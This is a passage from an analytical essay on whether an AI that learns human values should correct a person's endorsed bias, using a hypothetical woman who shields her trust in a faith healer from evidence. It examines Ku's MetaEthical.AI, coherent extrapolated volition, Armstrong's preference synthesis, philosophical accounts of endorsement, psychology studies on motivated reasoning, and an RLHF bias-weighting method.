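The weighted results are then combined by a social welfare function, which is economists' term for a rule that turns many people's rankings into a single ranking. Ku compares its result to a center of gravity. The AI applies such a function first to Ana's continuations and then to the results for different people.

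The simulation step resembles coherent extrapolated volition because it models what Ana would value after further thought and experience. She can learn the facts first in some continuations and protect her trust first in others, so the proposal doesn't require picking one order. The step that combines the continuations resembles a parliament, and Ku calls it a "parliamentary procedure", but the continuations don't trade votes, and their influence depends partly on how they arrived at their values.

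A commenter on the outline pointed out that the original combining step ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another, so it could not be used to compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that the rankings would have to cover gambles too. Otherwise, the AI could not work out whether Ana would accept a one-in-six chance of seeing the evidence, as in the parliament's bargain.

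The result also depends on which outcomes the AI treats as the same. If it counts recovery through the drug and recovery through the healer as one outcome, Ana's continuations will seem to agree more than if it counts them separately. Ku acknowledges this dependence and assumes, in the initial version, that the AI already has a correct way of dividing up the world.

### A standard that comes from Ana

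If an AI corrected Ana by a doctor's standard, she could reasonably ask who had put the doctor in charge. Ku's proposal avoids this objection because the AI would correct her only by criteria she already uses. The AI would also leave the cheering father alone if partiality towards his daughter meets his own criteria. Ku does not believe in norms that bind every possible agent, but expects people's criteria to overlap because they share an evolutionary history, and to differ subtly because of upbringing and environment.

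Ku's AI takes its standard from Ana but is supposed to follow her criteria further than she could. Ku argues that even the most virtuous people in history had moral flaws that are glaring in hindsight, so aligning a superintelligence requires better ethical reasoning than any human's. *Reminder*, a post on unsolved problems in moral philosophy, suggests that an AI could help people who are willing to question their moral beliefs by keeping them safe while they work out their own values. Ana is not willing, at least about the healer, but Ku's AI would not need her to be, since it could follow continuations in which she did question her trust.

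Ku contrasts this with an older proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, which extrapolates by simulating the whole person. The simulated person might grow wiser, but might also stagnate in their moral blind spots or gradually become somebody else. Ku would rather understand the process of moral reasoning precisely and extrapolate from that. These risks are a good reason not to let a simulated Ana think for a thousand years and then adopt her verdict. But Ku's AI also has to simulate Ana's brain, including its biases, so its advantage over Christiano's proposal depends on how reliably the weights favour the continuations in which she reasons well.

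The designer also keeps more influence than the phrase "her own criteria" suggests, because somebody has to choose the requirements for a good decision algorithm, the three weighting factors and the social welfare function. In the discussion of Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), a commenter points out that a being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict what a brain does without mentioning wants or beliefs. When Ku says that one description of a mind explains it better than another, the commenter asks for whom it is better, and would want an AI to model people by their own standards for what counts as wanting something. Ku thinks wants and beliefs are real whenever physical states play the right roles, so they are there for the AI to discover.

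The AI's interpretation of Ana could depend on which requirements it applies. Her refusal to hear evidence is effective if she is trying to stay loyal, but it obstructs her if she is trying to get well. The requirement of effectiveness therefore gives the AI some reason to treat her refusal as a genuine commitment. The requirement that the interpretation match her brain might support the second reading instead, for instance if her refusal weakened whenever she pictured the infection spreading.

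### When the protection is one of her criteria

The exchange closest to Ana's case also comes from the discussion of the 2021 talk. A commenter suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that many people may want to protect those views from further change and reflection. Ku replies that this is "no problem for my theory", because the theory avoids the distortions and follows the paths on which people reason correctly from their fundamental norms.

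This answer works well for someone who wants to freeze their views because of social pressure. Ana may refuse to hear evidence because the healer's followers would shun her if she listened, even though her own criteria give no weight to their approval. The AI would then have reason to favour continuations in which she escapes that pressure. But if "never reconsider my trust in the healer" is itself one of the rules by which she decides what to value, correct reasoning from her norms would include obeying it, and continuations that kept the error would gain weight for doing so.

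Her other criteria could offset this. In an invented example, her protection has a weight of 0.4 and her wish for medical correction has a weight of 0.6, and a continuation's optimality is the total weight of the criteria it satisfies. The continuation in which Ana stays loyal to the healer but sees a doctor for infections fully satisfies the wish for correction and half satisfies the protection. All three continuations get the full score for agential identity, and the AI multiplies the factors.

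| Continuation | Optimality | Likelihood | Share of influence | Share if all were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees the evidence and relies on the healer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 56% | 22% |
| Sees the evidence and stops trusting him | 0.6 | 0.1 | 12% | 33% |
| Sees the evidence, uses a doctor and stays loyal to him | 0.8 | 0.2 | 32% | 44% |

The Ana who never sees the evidence does worst by Ana's criteria alone, and gets more than half of the influence only because she is the most likely. Some weight for likelihood seems sensible, since otherwise a bizarre future in which Ana joins a rival sect might count as much as an ordinary one. But an effective protection makes ignorance likely, so weighting by likelihood can give Ana's error more influence the better it is protected. This weighting would help to correct the error only if she were likely to see the evidence anyway, perhaps because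 a worsening fever would frighten her into calling a doctor. The AI could reduce the problem by weighting each response by how likely it would be once Ana had seen the evidence, regardless of how likely she was to see it. That would take away much of her control over the result, and she might regard it as another way around her prohibition.

If the two criteria swapped weights, the version of Ana who never sees the evidence would have 70% of the influence, or 35% if all three continuations were equally likely. As in Armstrong's synthesis, the more strongly a person protects an error, the more of it is preserved.

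Ana could survive even if that version of her gets a large share. Before comparing people, Ku's AI translates their values into the things in the world that their concepts refer to. On Ku's theory of meaning, a concept can work like a description, and what it refers to depends on the facts. If Ana wants "whatever clears my infection", the description refers to the antibiotics even though she thinks of the healer. All three continuations might want this, so the AI could give her the drug without deciding which of them was right about the healer. This would fail if she wanted the healer's treatment for its own sake, and it doesn't settle whether the AI should show her the evidence.

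### What counts as a distortion

A commenter on the 2019 outline challenged excluding distortions from Ana's future, asking how an AI could tell a distortion from a legitimate change when "One person's bias may be another person's taste". The commenter also argued that much of what makes a person unique lies in their distortions, and asked whether the same question arises for the higher-order criteria themselves.

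Ku defines a distortion as any change in value that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. Ku expects this to cover changes caused by noise, biases and mere associations, though these causes are not part of the definition. If Ana turned against the healer because his hall smelled of the hospital where her mother died, or grew more devoted to him only because of the pleasant music at his services, the change would probably be a distortion. The definition doesn't require everyone to end up with the same values, since people can have different criteria, and even a shared criterion can take account of a person's present state.

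This deals well with tastes and accidents, but it doesn't settle the case of a protected error. Suppose Ana sees the evidence and stops trusting the healer. The change is legitimate by her wish for medical correction, but it looks like a distortion by her protection, which rules it out. Ku's definition requires a change to satisfy her criteria, but it includes no rule for when they conflict. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that both continuations in which she sees the evidence deserve full marks for identity. If her protection halved those marks, the Ana who never sees the evidence would have 72% of the influence instead of 56%.

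The definition also applies only to changes, and Ana's trust is already in place. A continuation in which her values never change contains no distortion, however badly she acquired them. The identity factor can keep new biases out of the simulation, but correcting old ones depends on the optimality factor, and therefore on which decision criteria she has.

Ku replies that a rejected criterion is something like a prima facie reason that other reasons overrule, rather than a distortion. Ana's protection of her trust in the healer could therefore be a real criterion and still be overruled by her respect for evidence, and the AI would not have to pretend that she never held it. Ku says that judging whether a criterion is rational requires a higher-order criterion, unless the criterion is reflective and applies to itself. This exception matters for Ana because a rule such as "never reconsider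 my trust in the healer, and never reconsider this rule" passes its own test. Her other criteria can still overrule the rule if they carry more weight, but if the rule carries the most weight, Ku's account gives the AI no reason to decide against it.

Ku suspects that people's higher-order criteria amount to some form of reflective equilibrium. If so, Ana's protection of her error from correction would have to fit with the rest of what she accepts, and it fits badly with her view that evidence should correct medical judgement. But this is only a guess, and Ku's official theory does not specify which criteria people have. This keeps the designer from imposing their own standards, but it also leaves the AI without a remedy for a person whose deepest criterion is to protect an error.

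Nobody can yet run the procedure to learn which kind of person Ana is. One commenter on the 2019 introduction thought the proposal's assumptions made it unworkable in practice but that it might serve as a model of the ideal. Ku said that almost all of the code was computable in principle, though it could take astronomically long to run. About 42% of its procedures had automated tests, generally the easier ones. Ku expects a scaled-down version to use heuristics to estimate people's values from data about them, instead of reading their brains directly. For Ana, that would mean inferring her criteria from what she says and does, but the same evidence may fit both a rule she reasons by and a habit that gets in the way of her reasoning.

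## Is an endorsed bias a value or a mistake?

The four proposals differ first in how much weight they give Ana's approval of her own trust. Her approval could be decisive, so that anything she endorses on reflection is one of her values. It could be evidence about her values, which better evidence might outweigh. Or it could be one more preference, which prevails only if it is strong enough.

None of the four approaches lets Ana's spoken approval settle the matter by itself. Armstrong states directly that preference synthesis treats it as one more preference, though his false-belief filter removes factual mistakes however much she approves of them. The answers for the other three are inferences from their rules. Under coherent extrapolated volition, Ana's approval is evidence of what she would approve of if she knew more, and that better-informed approval counts instead, unless the AI first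 asks the present Ana what it may extrapolate. In the moral parliament, her approval is evidence of which moral theories she finds plausible. Ku treats the criteria by which Ana actually decides what to value as decisive, and what she says about them as only a clue to what they are.

### Why approval might carry authority

The classic argument for letting approval settle the matter comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about which desires should move them. He compared two addicts with the same craving. One hates it and struggles against it, so when he takes the drug he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The other is happy to be an addict and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade, so on Frankfurt's view he has made it his own.

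Frankfurt's account gives Ana a serious defence, because she protects her trust much as the happy addict protects his craving. An AI that removed either attachment would be removing something the person had adopted, not just something that had happened to them. But the addict may know everything about his drug, while Ana may have adopted her trust only because she thinks the healer can clear infections.

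The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that desires about desires are still desires, so adding one to a conflict does not explain why it should win. Ana's case supports this objection, since both of her conflicting wishes about correction are higher-order. Watson proposed looking at what people judge to be good, which can differ from even their strongest desires. A mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby sees nothing good in doing so. By this test, an AI would ask whether Ana thinks it good to trust the healer or is merely afraid of losing him. The distinction is useful, but her judgement that the trust is good could rest on the same medical mistake as the trust.

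Frankfurt later replied that approval can be final without being arbitrary. Someone checking a sum may reasonably stop when they are confident that further checking would give the same answer. Similarly, Frankfurt considers a commitment decisive if the person makes it without reservation and believes that no further accurate inquiry would change their mind. Ana's prohibition casts doubt on whether she meets this condition, since a person who was sure that the evidence would support her would have less reason to forbid it. But she might have other reasons, such as finding the arguments exhausting or thinking that listening to them would insult the healer.

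The reply explains why people don't need an endless series of higher desires, but being confident does not make a person right. A follower with no doubts would meet Frankfurt's condition even if the healer's remedies were useless. Watson's objection therefore still counts against any proposal that treats approval as decisive in itself. It also supports Armstrong's decision to weigh meta-preferences against other preferences.

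### Asking an idealized Ana

Coherent extrapolated volition defers to a better-informed Ana instead of the present one. The corresponding view in moral philosophy is that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. This view explains how people can be wrong about their own values without appealing to an external moral law. For example, someone who dotes on a puppy that is secretly a robot without feelings would stop worrying about its happiness if they knew what it was.

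The robot puppy is an easy case because the owner's aim stays the same and only the information changes. People's aims are usually mixed together with their beliefs and habits, so an AI can't improve everything else and then check that the aims are still there. An idealization therefore partly creates the values it is supposed to find, and somebody has to decide which changes are improvements.

Giving people all the relevant facts may not be neutral, because facts and experiences can change people's values as well as inform them. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods or bad arguments regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about this could reasonably refuse to read it. They would call the change brainwashing before reading the book, but afterwards they would say it had opened their eyes. Full information raises the same problem on a larger scale. A mind that could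 hold all of it might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and might want things no present human could understand. Even if that mind had grown out of Ana's, she might have no reason to trust it.

A defender of idealization can reply that no hidden fact could show a fully informed person's choice to be mistaken, which is a good reason to take that person's verdict seriously. But two versions of Ana might learn the same facts by different routes and disagree about loyalty without either of them missing anything. There is also no obvious way to choose between the routes. If the present Ana chooses, she can veto any route that threatens her trust. Letting the idealized Ana choose assumes the result the procedure was meant to produce, and if a designer chooses, the standard no longer comes from Ana.

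Ana could use these doubts about idealized selves to defend her prohibition. A long course on the psychology of faith healing might turn her into a woman who despises loyalty, and she has no obvious duty to defer to that woman. This is a reasonable defence of her loyalty, but it does little to justify her decision about the infection, because she already wants to recover and could learn how from a laboratory result. The doubts therefore weaken the case for using coherent extrapolated volition to decide how loyal Ana should be, but mostly leave intact the case for using it to correct her about antibiotics.

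A more modest use of idealization is to treat the views of a better-informed self as advice, and let people decide how much to rely on it. This would suit most people, but Ana has already decided to give such advice about the healer no weight, and she decided this without the information the advice would contain.

### Armstrong's attempts to draw the line

Armstrong looked for a test that needs only the person as they are now. In the simplest example in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, a toy agent does not realise that random numbers affect how it values objects, so its model of itself omits this anchoring effect. Armstrong suggests that the model, though wrong about the agent's behaviour, could be right about the agent's values, in which case the anchoring is a bias. In a later example, the agent blocks the number whenever it knows about the effect, which is stronger evidence that the anchoring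 is a bias.

Unlike the agent, Ana acts to preserve her tendency, by blocking what would weaken it. Even if acting against a tendency marks it as a bias, acting to preserve it isn't enough to mark it as a value, because the verdict also depends on how she pictures herself. If she thinks she judges the healer as fairly as she would judge any doctor, her picture leaves out her habit of discounting evidence, just as the agent's leaves out the anchoring, and an AI could class the habit as a bias. If she thinks she makes allowances for him because she owes him loyalty, the habit is part of her picture and the test would count it as a value, though her prohibition could be the same as in the first case.

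People's views of themselves also change. A commenter on the post imagines a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing their mind about whether it satisfies their real preferences, although the experience of taking it stays the same. The philosopher might never know when they had finished revising their opinion. Someone replying to the comment accepts that the line between values and biases may be indeterminate in principle, but maintains that good judgements are still possible in practice.

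*Normative assumptions* examines how people make those judgements. It starts from an anchoring experiment in which people offer less for a product after hearing a low random number. In a second version, the seller insults some buyers and compliments others, and the insulted buyers offer less. In a third, the whole exchange is also broadcast to the world. The behaviour is the same each time, but the post classes the effect of the random number as a bias, the effect of the public insult as perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult as something in between. On this account, calling a choice irrational largely means that whatever influenced it doesn't matter to the person.

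The healer's kindness clearly matters to Ana, so by this test her attachment to him looks like a value. But if her trust is a prediction that he can clear an infection, his kindness is as irrelevant to it as the random number is to a price. The test therefore works only if an observer already knows what her trust is about.

*Normative assumptions* also relies on the stories people tell about themselves. People tend to dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks they could lose without changing who they are, and to treat strong emotions as a source of real values. A commenter similarly argues that someone who loses money to a scheme that exploits their inconsistent choices could be rational if they simply enjoyed making those choices. The commenter says observers reject this explanation only because it isn't the kind of thing people care about. The approach plausibly describes how people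 talk, but as a rule for an AI it would favour large errors over small ones. After years of devotion, Ana's trust in the healer is central to her story about herself, and it would be central whether or not the healer had ever cured anyone.

Asking people to label their own biases doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who is unreliable about the healer may also be unreliable when she says she is unbiased about him. If a doctor does the labelling, the AI is assessing her judgement using the doctor's, which has its own biases. The post suggests that designers first identify the main emotions and narratives, train an AI to recognise them, and only then let it interpret what people say. This might produce more sensible categories than leaving the AI to invent its own. But the designers would still have to decide whether to include devotion to a healer, and the post concedes that different cultures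 would make such choices very differently.

The question is hard partly because "bias" covers several kinds of thing, which Armstrong has tried to list. Limited reasoning distorts a person's predictions. Weakness of will gives short-term preferences too much weight. A prejudice has the same form as a preference, but the person would rather be without it. Ana's attitude to the healer probably combines two kinds, because she gives too little weight to some of the evidence and also prefers to remain loyal. An AI could correct how she weighs the evidence without changing her loyalty if she had not protected both together.

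Armstrong's list also includes endorsed preferences. People's preferences contradict one another, so any single utility function has to sacrifice some that they approve of. If a sacrificed preference still influences a person's choices, it pulls them away from the new standard, as a bias does. In the layered version of the synthesis that reduces Ana's trust in the healer to zero, the trust would become a bias in this sense while she still endorsed it. Calling it a bias would mean only that it was sacrificed to her other preferences, not that it rested on a mistake. An AI that treated the two as the same could end up correcting people just because their preferences conflict.

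### Do people approve of their own biases?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, suggest that the conflict between correcting people and respecting them is smaller than it looks. They describe a transplant surgeon who is woken at three in the morning to choose which patient will get a kidney. He is groggy, has no time to read the charts, and presumably likes some patients more than others. An AI could predict what he would decide if he were informed, alert and impartial. In their view, this would not impose an outside standard on him, because most people already accept that moral judgements should not depend on ignorance, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. People criticise their opponents for these faults, even when they don't hold themselves to the same standard.

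If this is true of bias in general, few people should be like Ana, because anyone who recognised their own bias would want to get rid of it. Psychologists have long found support for part of this view. People deny that common biases influence them but readily see the same biases in others, a pattern known as the bias blind spot. Someone with this blind spot resembles the toy agent that leaves anchoring out of its model of itself, and would presumably reject the bias on noticing it.

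Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo have tested the other half, whether people object to biases that they do notice. They began with judgements about other people. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2020) found across three studies that participants accepted moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that an objective reading of the evidence would not support. *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* describes one of these cases in more detail. A doctor tells someone that their spouse is unlikely to recover, and the person knows that optimism would comfort the spouse. Participants reported what the person would believe from the evidence alone and what the person ought to believe, and the second answer was more optimistic.

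Another case concerned a groom whose own evidence suggested a 70% chance of divorce. Participants judged him more justified in believing that the chance was zero than in believing it was 70%, and they agreed more strongly that he had sufficient evidence for the zero belief. It therefore seems that people can weigh a belief's moral value against the evidence, and that moral value can also lower the amount of evidence they think the belief requires. If loyalty has lowered Ana's standard of evidence for the healer, she might sincerely deny that she ignores evidence about him.

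People's approval of bias in others is weaker evidence that they endorse it in themselves than it appears. They might think that others should reason this way but that they themselves should not, as Cusimano points out in PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*. In the next set of experiments, reported in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) asked people about their own beliefs. They use "bias" to mean letting considerations unrelated to a belief's accuracy affect whether one holds it.

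| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b | 122 and 225 | Rate claims such as "God exists" for confidence, evidence and moral value | Moral value predicted belief even after accounting for the evidence people thought they had |
| 2 | 1,070 | Judge the quality of a study of restaurant tips | 74% said moral concern had influenced them the right amount |
| 3 | 700 | Accept or reject the finding of a similar study, and rate bias in themselves and others | 60% said the right amount |
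| 4 | 800 | Accept or reject a finding about puberty blockers | 76% and 78% said the right amount for two opposing concerns |

In the first pair of studies, participants believed 90% of the claims that they thought their evidence favoured and 17% of the others. Among the fifth of claims that they rated most morally valuable, they believed 43% of those that they thought their evidence did not favour. On average, they felt fairly justified in holding these unsupported beliefs, at 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Once Cusimano and Lombrozo took moral value into account, thinking that a belief would make life easier or make one more popular did not help predict who held it.

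The second study tried to produce a bias and see whether people noticed it. Participants read about one of two similar studies carried out in Houston restaurants in the 1990s. One found that white customers left larger tips than non-white customers, and the other found no demographic differences. Some participants read only about the methods and aims, while others also read the results. On average, participants rated the study that found a racial difference 3.84 out of 7 without the result and 3.49 with it, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The result made almost no difference to ratings of the other study. Participants who read about the racial difference also said they were more influenced by the thought that such beliefs are disrespectful, at 4.24 compared with 3.59 among those who saw only the aims. The effects are modest, but people reported more bias in the one condition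 where the experiment had produced it.

In the third study, 70% accepted the finding of no racial difference and 53% accepted the finding of a difference. Those who accepted the racial difference showed the usual blind spot, rating moral bias at 3.6 in themselves and 4.7 in others. Those who did not accept it were the most likely to have let moral concern affect their judgement, but they showed no such blind spot, rating both at about 4.5. Participants still saw more wishful thinking in others than in themselves.

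The fourth study was about puberty blockers. Some participants worried more about teenagers who get treatment and regret it, and others about teenagers who need treatment and never get it. Each participant read one of two findings about adolescents who had taken the drugs for two years, either that their psychological functioning had improved or that their gender dysphoria had not. Participants rated both worries on seven-point scales. For each additional point of worry about regret relative to worry about missed treatment, the odds of accepting the encouraging finding were about 19% lower, and the odds of accepting the discouraging one were about 27% higher. Both groups tended to recognise that their worries had influenced them, and most participants approved of that influence.

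The percentages who said "the right amount" overstate how many people approve of a bias, because they include people who reported little influence and approved of that. Better evidence is that approval hardly fell as reported influence rose, apart from a slight drop for one of the two concerns in the fourth study. The main patterns also held among participants who approved of their own reasoning. Their approval does not show that they were making a mistake. Cusimano and Lombrozo take no position on whether they were, and note that it can be reasonable to demand stronger evidence for a claim that would do more harm if false.

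Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's claim therefore holds up well for ignorance, fatigue and confusion, which hardly anyone defends, but poorly for bias that serves a moral purpose. They count favouritism towards family and friends as a source of error, but many of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants thought loyalty could justify giving a friend more benefit of the doubt than the evidence supports. An AI that removed this favouritism from everyone's judgements would impose a standard that some people reject, including the father who cheers for his daughter's team.

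However, the experiments do not show that many people are like Ana. Approving of a bias in a questionnaire is not the same as refusing to have it corrected, and some participants might have welcomed a good argument against the bias they had just approved. The researchers did not ask participants to turn down evidence or silence a critic, and nobody's health was at stake in judging how much strangers tipped in Houston. At the end of the fourth study, participants received a link to the full paper and references to newer research, but the researchers did not measure whether they read any of it. Cusimano and Lombrozo predict that people who think their bias is justified will "dismiss and resist" attempts to remove it. They did not test this, and in 2023 they knew of no attempt to change such people's minds by arguing for the value of impartiality.

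### Discounting biased feedback

AI developers already face a version of this question when they train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that scores answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving less weight to choices that look biased. They start from the usual assumption about how choices relate to scores:

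probability of choosing A over B = logistic(β × (score of A − score of B))

The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The parameter β represents how reliably people choose the answer with the higher score. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss and reveals nothing about the scores. Developers usually give β one fixed value for everybody. Horter and colleagues calculate it separately for each choice:

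β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

D is another language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ sets how much suspected bias is acceptable, and k sets how sharply β falls beyond that point. For the larger of their two datasets, they used θ = 0.4 and k = 30, so a choice with a 30% probability of bias gets a β of about 0.95, and one with a 50% probability gets about 0.05.

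The method worked well on errors with a known answer, such as the Linda problem, in which most people think a woman is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although this can't be true. Horter and colleagues trained a model on data in which three out of four choices favoured the biased answer. The trained model gave the unbiased answer about 2% of the time with β fixed at 1 and 67.6% of the time with the adjusted β, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training. The gains exceeded 80 percentage points for every type of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but were at most 1 point where its accuracy was below 55%.

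Horter and colleagues simulated their feedback by marking the biased answer as the preferred one in most comparisons, so there were no annotators to ask which of their tendencies they endorsed. Their method would not use an endorsement anyway, since the judge sees only the prompt, the two answers and the choice. A person's approval of a bias therefore counts for even less here than in any of the four proposals. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences, which biases can obscure. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule explicit feedback, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

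That reply is convincing for the Linda problem, since people who understand the arithmetic have no reason to defend their first answer. It is less convincing for a bias that someone has adopted for moral reasons. Suppose Ana were an annotator who preferred an answer that sent a patient to a faith healer. The judge would probably flag her choice, which would then count for almost nothing, whether she had overlooked the evidence or had knowingly put loyalty first. This would be the right result for a medical assistant that serves the public, because her endorsement has no authority over other people's treatment, whatever authority it has over her own. But if the assistant served only Ana, giving her choice so little weight would discard her loyalty along with her mistake.

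To separate mistakes from values, developers could briefly explain the suspected bias whenever the judge flagged a choice, then ask whether the annotator still stood by the choice and why. Most people who had got a Linda problem wrong would correct themselves, and people with a considered loyalty could say so. Ana would decline to read the explanation, and the developers would have to decide what her refusal meant.

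## When a person endorses different standards in different parts of life

The judge in Horter and colleagues' method looks for the same kinds of bias in every choice, but Ana uses different standards in different parts of her life and approves of doing so. She wants to change her medical beliefs when the evidence goes against them, but to keep her religious beliefs even when the evidence seems to go against those. When her brother explains why he can't repay a loan, she believes an excuse she would never accept from a tenant, and she thinks a sister should believe it.

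An AI could respect all three of her standards on most days. The infection makes this difficult because two of them apply to it.

### Different standards and contradictory ones

A referee who penalises every foul on Saturday may let her son cheat at cards on Sunday. She can hold both standards without being confused, because they apply to different subjects. They conflict only if she has to referee her son's match, since both would then apply to the same foul. In general, two standards contradict each other only when some question falls under both and no answer satisfies both.

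*A theory of human values* gives an example of a reasonable exception. People might value honesty in general but allow lying in games or at masked balls, because the usual advantages of honesty, such as reputation and easier coordination, are deliberately absent there. This suggests roughly checking Ana's exceptions by asking whether the reason for a standard still holds where she sets it aside. She wants evidence in medicine because medical mistakes could kill her. Both of her exceptions pass this check because they expose her to much less danger. A mistake about her brother's excuse costs her some money, which she would rather lose than start checking up on him, and her prayers are even less dangerous.

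The infection doesn't pass, because medical mistakes are what she has to fear from it. But her reason for staying firm also applies, since she thinks a faith that gives way at the first serious illness was never worth much. She therefore faces a contradiction, and pointing out that religion and medicine are different subjects won't remove it.

### Evidence that standards vary by subject

Psychologists have found that many people expect different things of science and religion. In *Science demands explanation, religion tolerates mystery*, Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo (2020) showed 208 American adults 70 "why" questions from a question-and-answer website, ten from each of seven subject areas. On seven-point scales, about half of the participants rated how strongly each question demanded an explanation, and the others rated "It's a mystery" as an answer. The table shows how far the ratings for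 each subject area differed from those for science.

| Subject | Demand for an explanation | Acceptance of "It's a mystery" |
|---|---|---|
| Health | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| Psychology | −0.71 | +0.94 |
| Philosophy | −0.75 | +1.14 |
| Religion | −1.39 | +1.81 |
| The supernatural | −1.57 | +1.88 |

The differences for health and mathematics were small enough to be chance. The gap for religion also appeared among the most religious quarter of participants, at 0.73 points for explanation and 1.37 for mystery, so it seems unlikely to arise only because people who doubt a religious story see nothing in it to explain. It persisted in a second study that controlled for people's confidence in the claims behind the questions, and in a third that compared scientific and religious claims that the same person held with equal confidence. In the third study, the gap was related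 to whether participants thought that humans could understand the explanation, that the same explanation was true for everyone, and that anyone ought to look for it.

Participants treated health much as they treated science, so most people would probably want evidence when deciding how to treat an infection. But a typical health question in the study was why calcium helps to treat osteoporosis, and Liquin and colleagues deliberately left out beliefs that mix religion and science, such as the belief that prayer can cure disease. Their results therefore do not show which standard people would apply to Ana's healer.

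*Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science* (Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo, 2023) reports a set of studies, with 707 participants, on what people count as a good reason to believe something. The first study surveyed 371 adults in the 12 American states with the highest proportions of evangelical Christians. Participants rated reasons such as "There is good scientific evidence for it" and "My heart tells me it's true". Some rated them for scientific and religious claims, while others rated them while imagining themselves in a school laboratory and in a place of worship. Evidence and making sense of things were the leading reasons in both domains, but the religious cues made people more willing to accept intuition, the beliefs of loved ones and moral benefits as reasons too.

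An AI that questioned Ana about her standards would have to allow for this effect. She might sincerely defend her trust in the healer by citing his cures if the AI asked her in a clinic, and by citing what her heart tells her if it asked her in his hall.

The third study by Metz and colleagues found that people can apply different standards to beliefs about the same subject. People who reject the scientific consensus on topics such as vaccination often hold their view the way others hold religious beliefs, while people who deny that God exists hold theirs more the way others hold scientific beliefs. So Ana could hold her belief that the healer clears infections the way others hold religious beliefs, even though its subject is medical.

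One way to find out is to look at where the belief guides her actions. Liquin and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen that religious convictions guide action only in certain settings, whereas factual beliefs guide it everywhere. If Ana's daughter had a high fever at night and Ana called an ambulance without thinking of the healer, her belief in his cures would look more like a religious conviction, and she might not be relying on it as medicine. But she decided to go to him with her own infection, which is evidence against this reading.

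Other findings help explain why she might resist evidence in one domain and welcome it in the other. Participants in *Varieties of Ignorance* (2022) saw ignorance as a greater threat to science than to religion. Similarly, Ana could worry if nobody knew how a drug worked but not mind that nobody knows how the healer works. Metz and colleagues also report a 2023 finding by Gill and Lombrozo that people see seeking further evidence as a sign of commitment to science and forgoing it as a sign of commitment to religion. If Ana shares this view, reading the laboratory result would feel slightly disloyal, whatever the result was.

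Standards can also change with the stage of a decision. Cusimano and Lombrozo describe research in which participants thought that someone deciding whether to open a small business should be realistic about the chance of success, but that someone who had already opened one should be overconfident. Ana could similarly use evidence to choose her treatment and then rely on her faith to get through it.

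These studies support the idea that one person can hold several standards, at least among Americans, most of them from Christian backgrounds. They are weaker evidence that people want to keep those standards separate, since someone might excuse a mystery in religion without thinking about it and feel uncomfortable once a researcher pointed out the difference in standards.

### Who decides what kind of question the infection is

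Ana's doctor attributes her infection to bacteria, and her healer sees it as a trial of faith. If the AI classifies the infection as medical, her own standards require it to show her the laboratory result, but if it classifies the infection as religious, they require it to leave her alone. Either way, the AI could truthfully say that it had followed a rule she endorses. Whoever classifies the infection can therefore largely decide what happens to her without saying whether health or loyalty matters more.

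This problem arises in Armstrong's synthesis when a concept has to be extended to an unfamiliar case. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the synthesis for an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into separate bins. Purple eggs and purple cubes then arrive. The robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as a red cube that counts for less, or use two extra bins for the intermediate objects. In the post, the choice depends on how machine learning extends concepts, on the designers' defaults, or on the robot's own meta-preferences.

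The AI could handle Ana's infection in the same three ways. It could apply neither of her standards, apply both at reduced strength, or treat "healing" as a separate domain and work out what standard she has for it. She may have no settled standard for healing, in which case the third option would have the AI write one for her, even though it sounds the most respectful.

The toy model also has a twenty-faced purple object whose colour is exactly halfway between red and blue. The robot uses its next strongest association, the sharpness of the edges, and decides that the object is closer to a cube. Another robot with other associations could decide that it is closer to an egg. Similarly, illness may remind one follower of hospitals and another of the healer's hands on her forehead, and an AI that relied on people's associations would give them different treatments for the same bacterial infection.

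Asking a panel would reduce the influence of any one person. Davoodi and Lombrozo used a suitable procedure, in which 20 to 30 people classified each of 358 explanations as belonging to religion, science, both or neither. Their explanations answered existential questions, though, and were not about treating infections. Allowing "both" as an answer would keep the panel from hiding a conflict by forcing every case into one domain. But the panel would report where most people draw the line between domains, and Ana has never agreed to follow that line.

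The standards are Ana's, so the AI could ask her which one applies, but she now knows what depends on her answer. The AI could look instead at how she classified similar cases before the conflict arose. If she took antibiotics for an abscessed tooth two years ago and didn't feel that she had betrayed anyone, she probably thought of infections as a medical matter. Nobody could have arranged this evidence to win the present argument, but it isn't conclusive, because she may have become more devout since then.

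### How extrapolation deals with the clash

Applying coherent extrapolated volition to Ana means asking whether her standards would still clash if she knew more and had time to think. They might not if she learned that the healer's teaching never forbade medicine and that she had added the prohibition herself. But if she concluded that the teaching does forbid it, and still wanted both to obey and to recover, her volition would be what Yudkowsky calls muddled.

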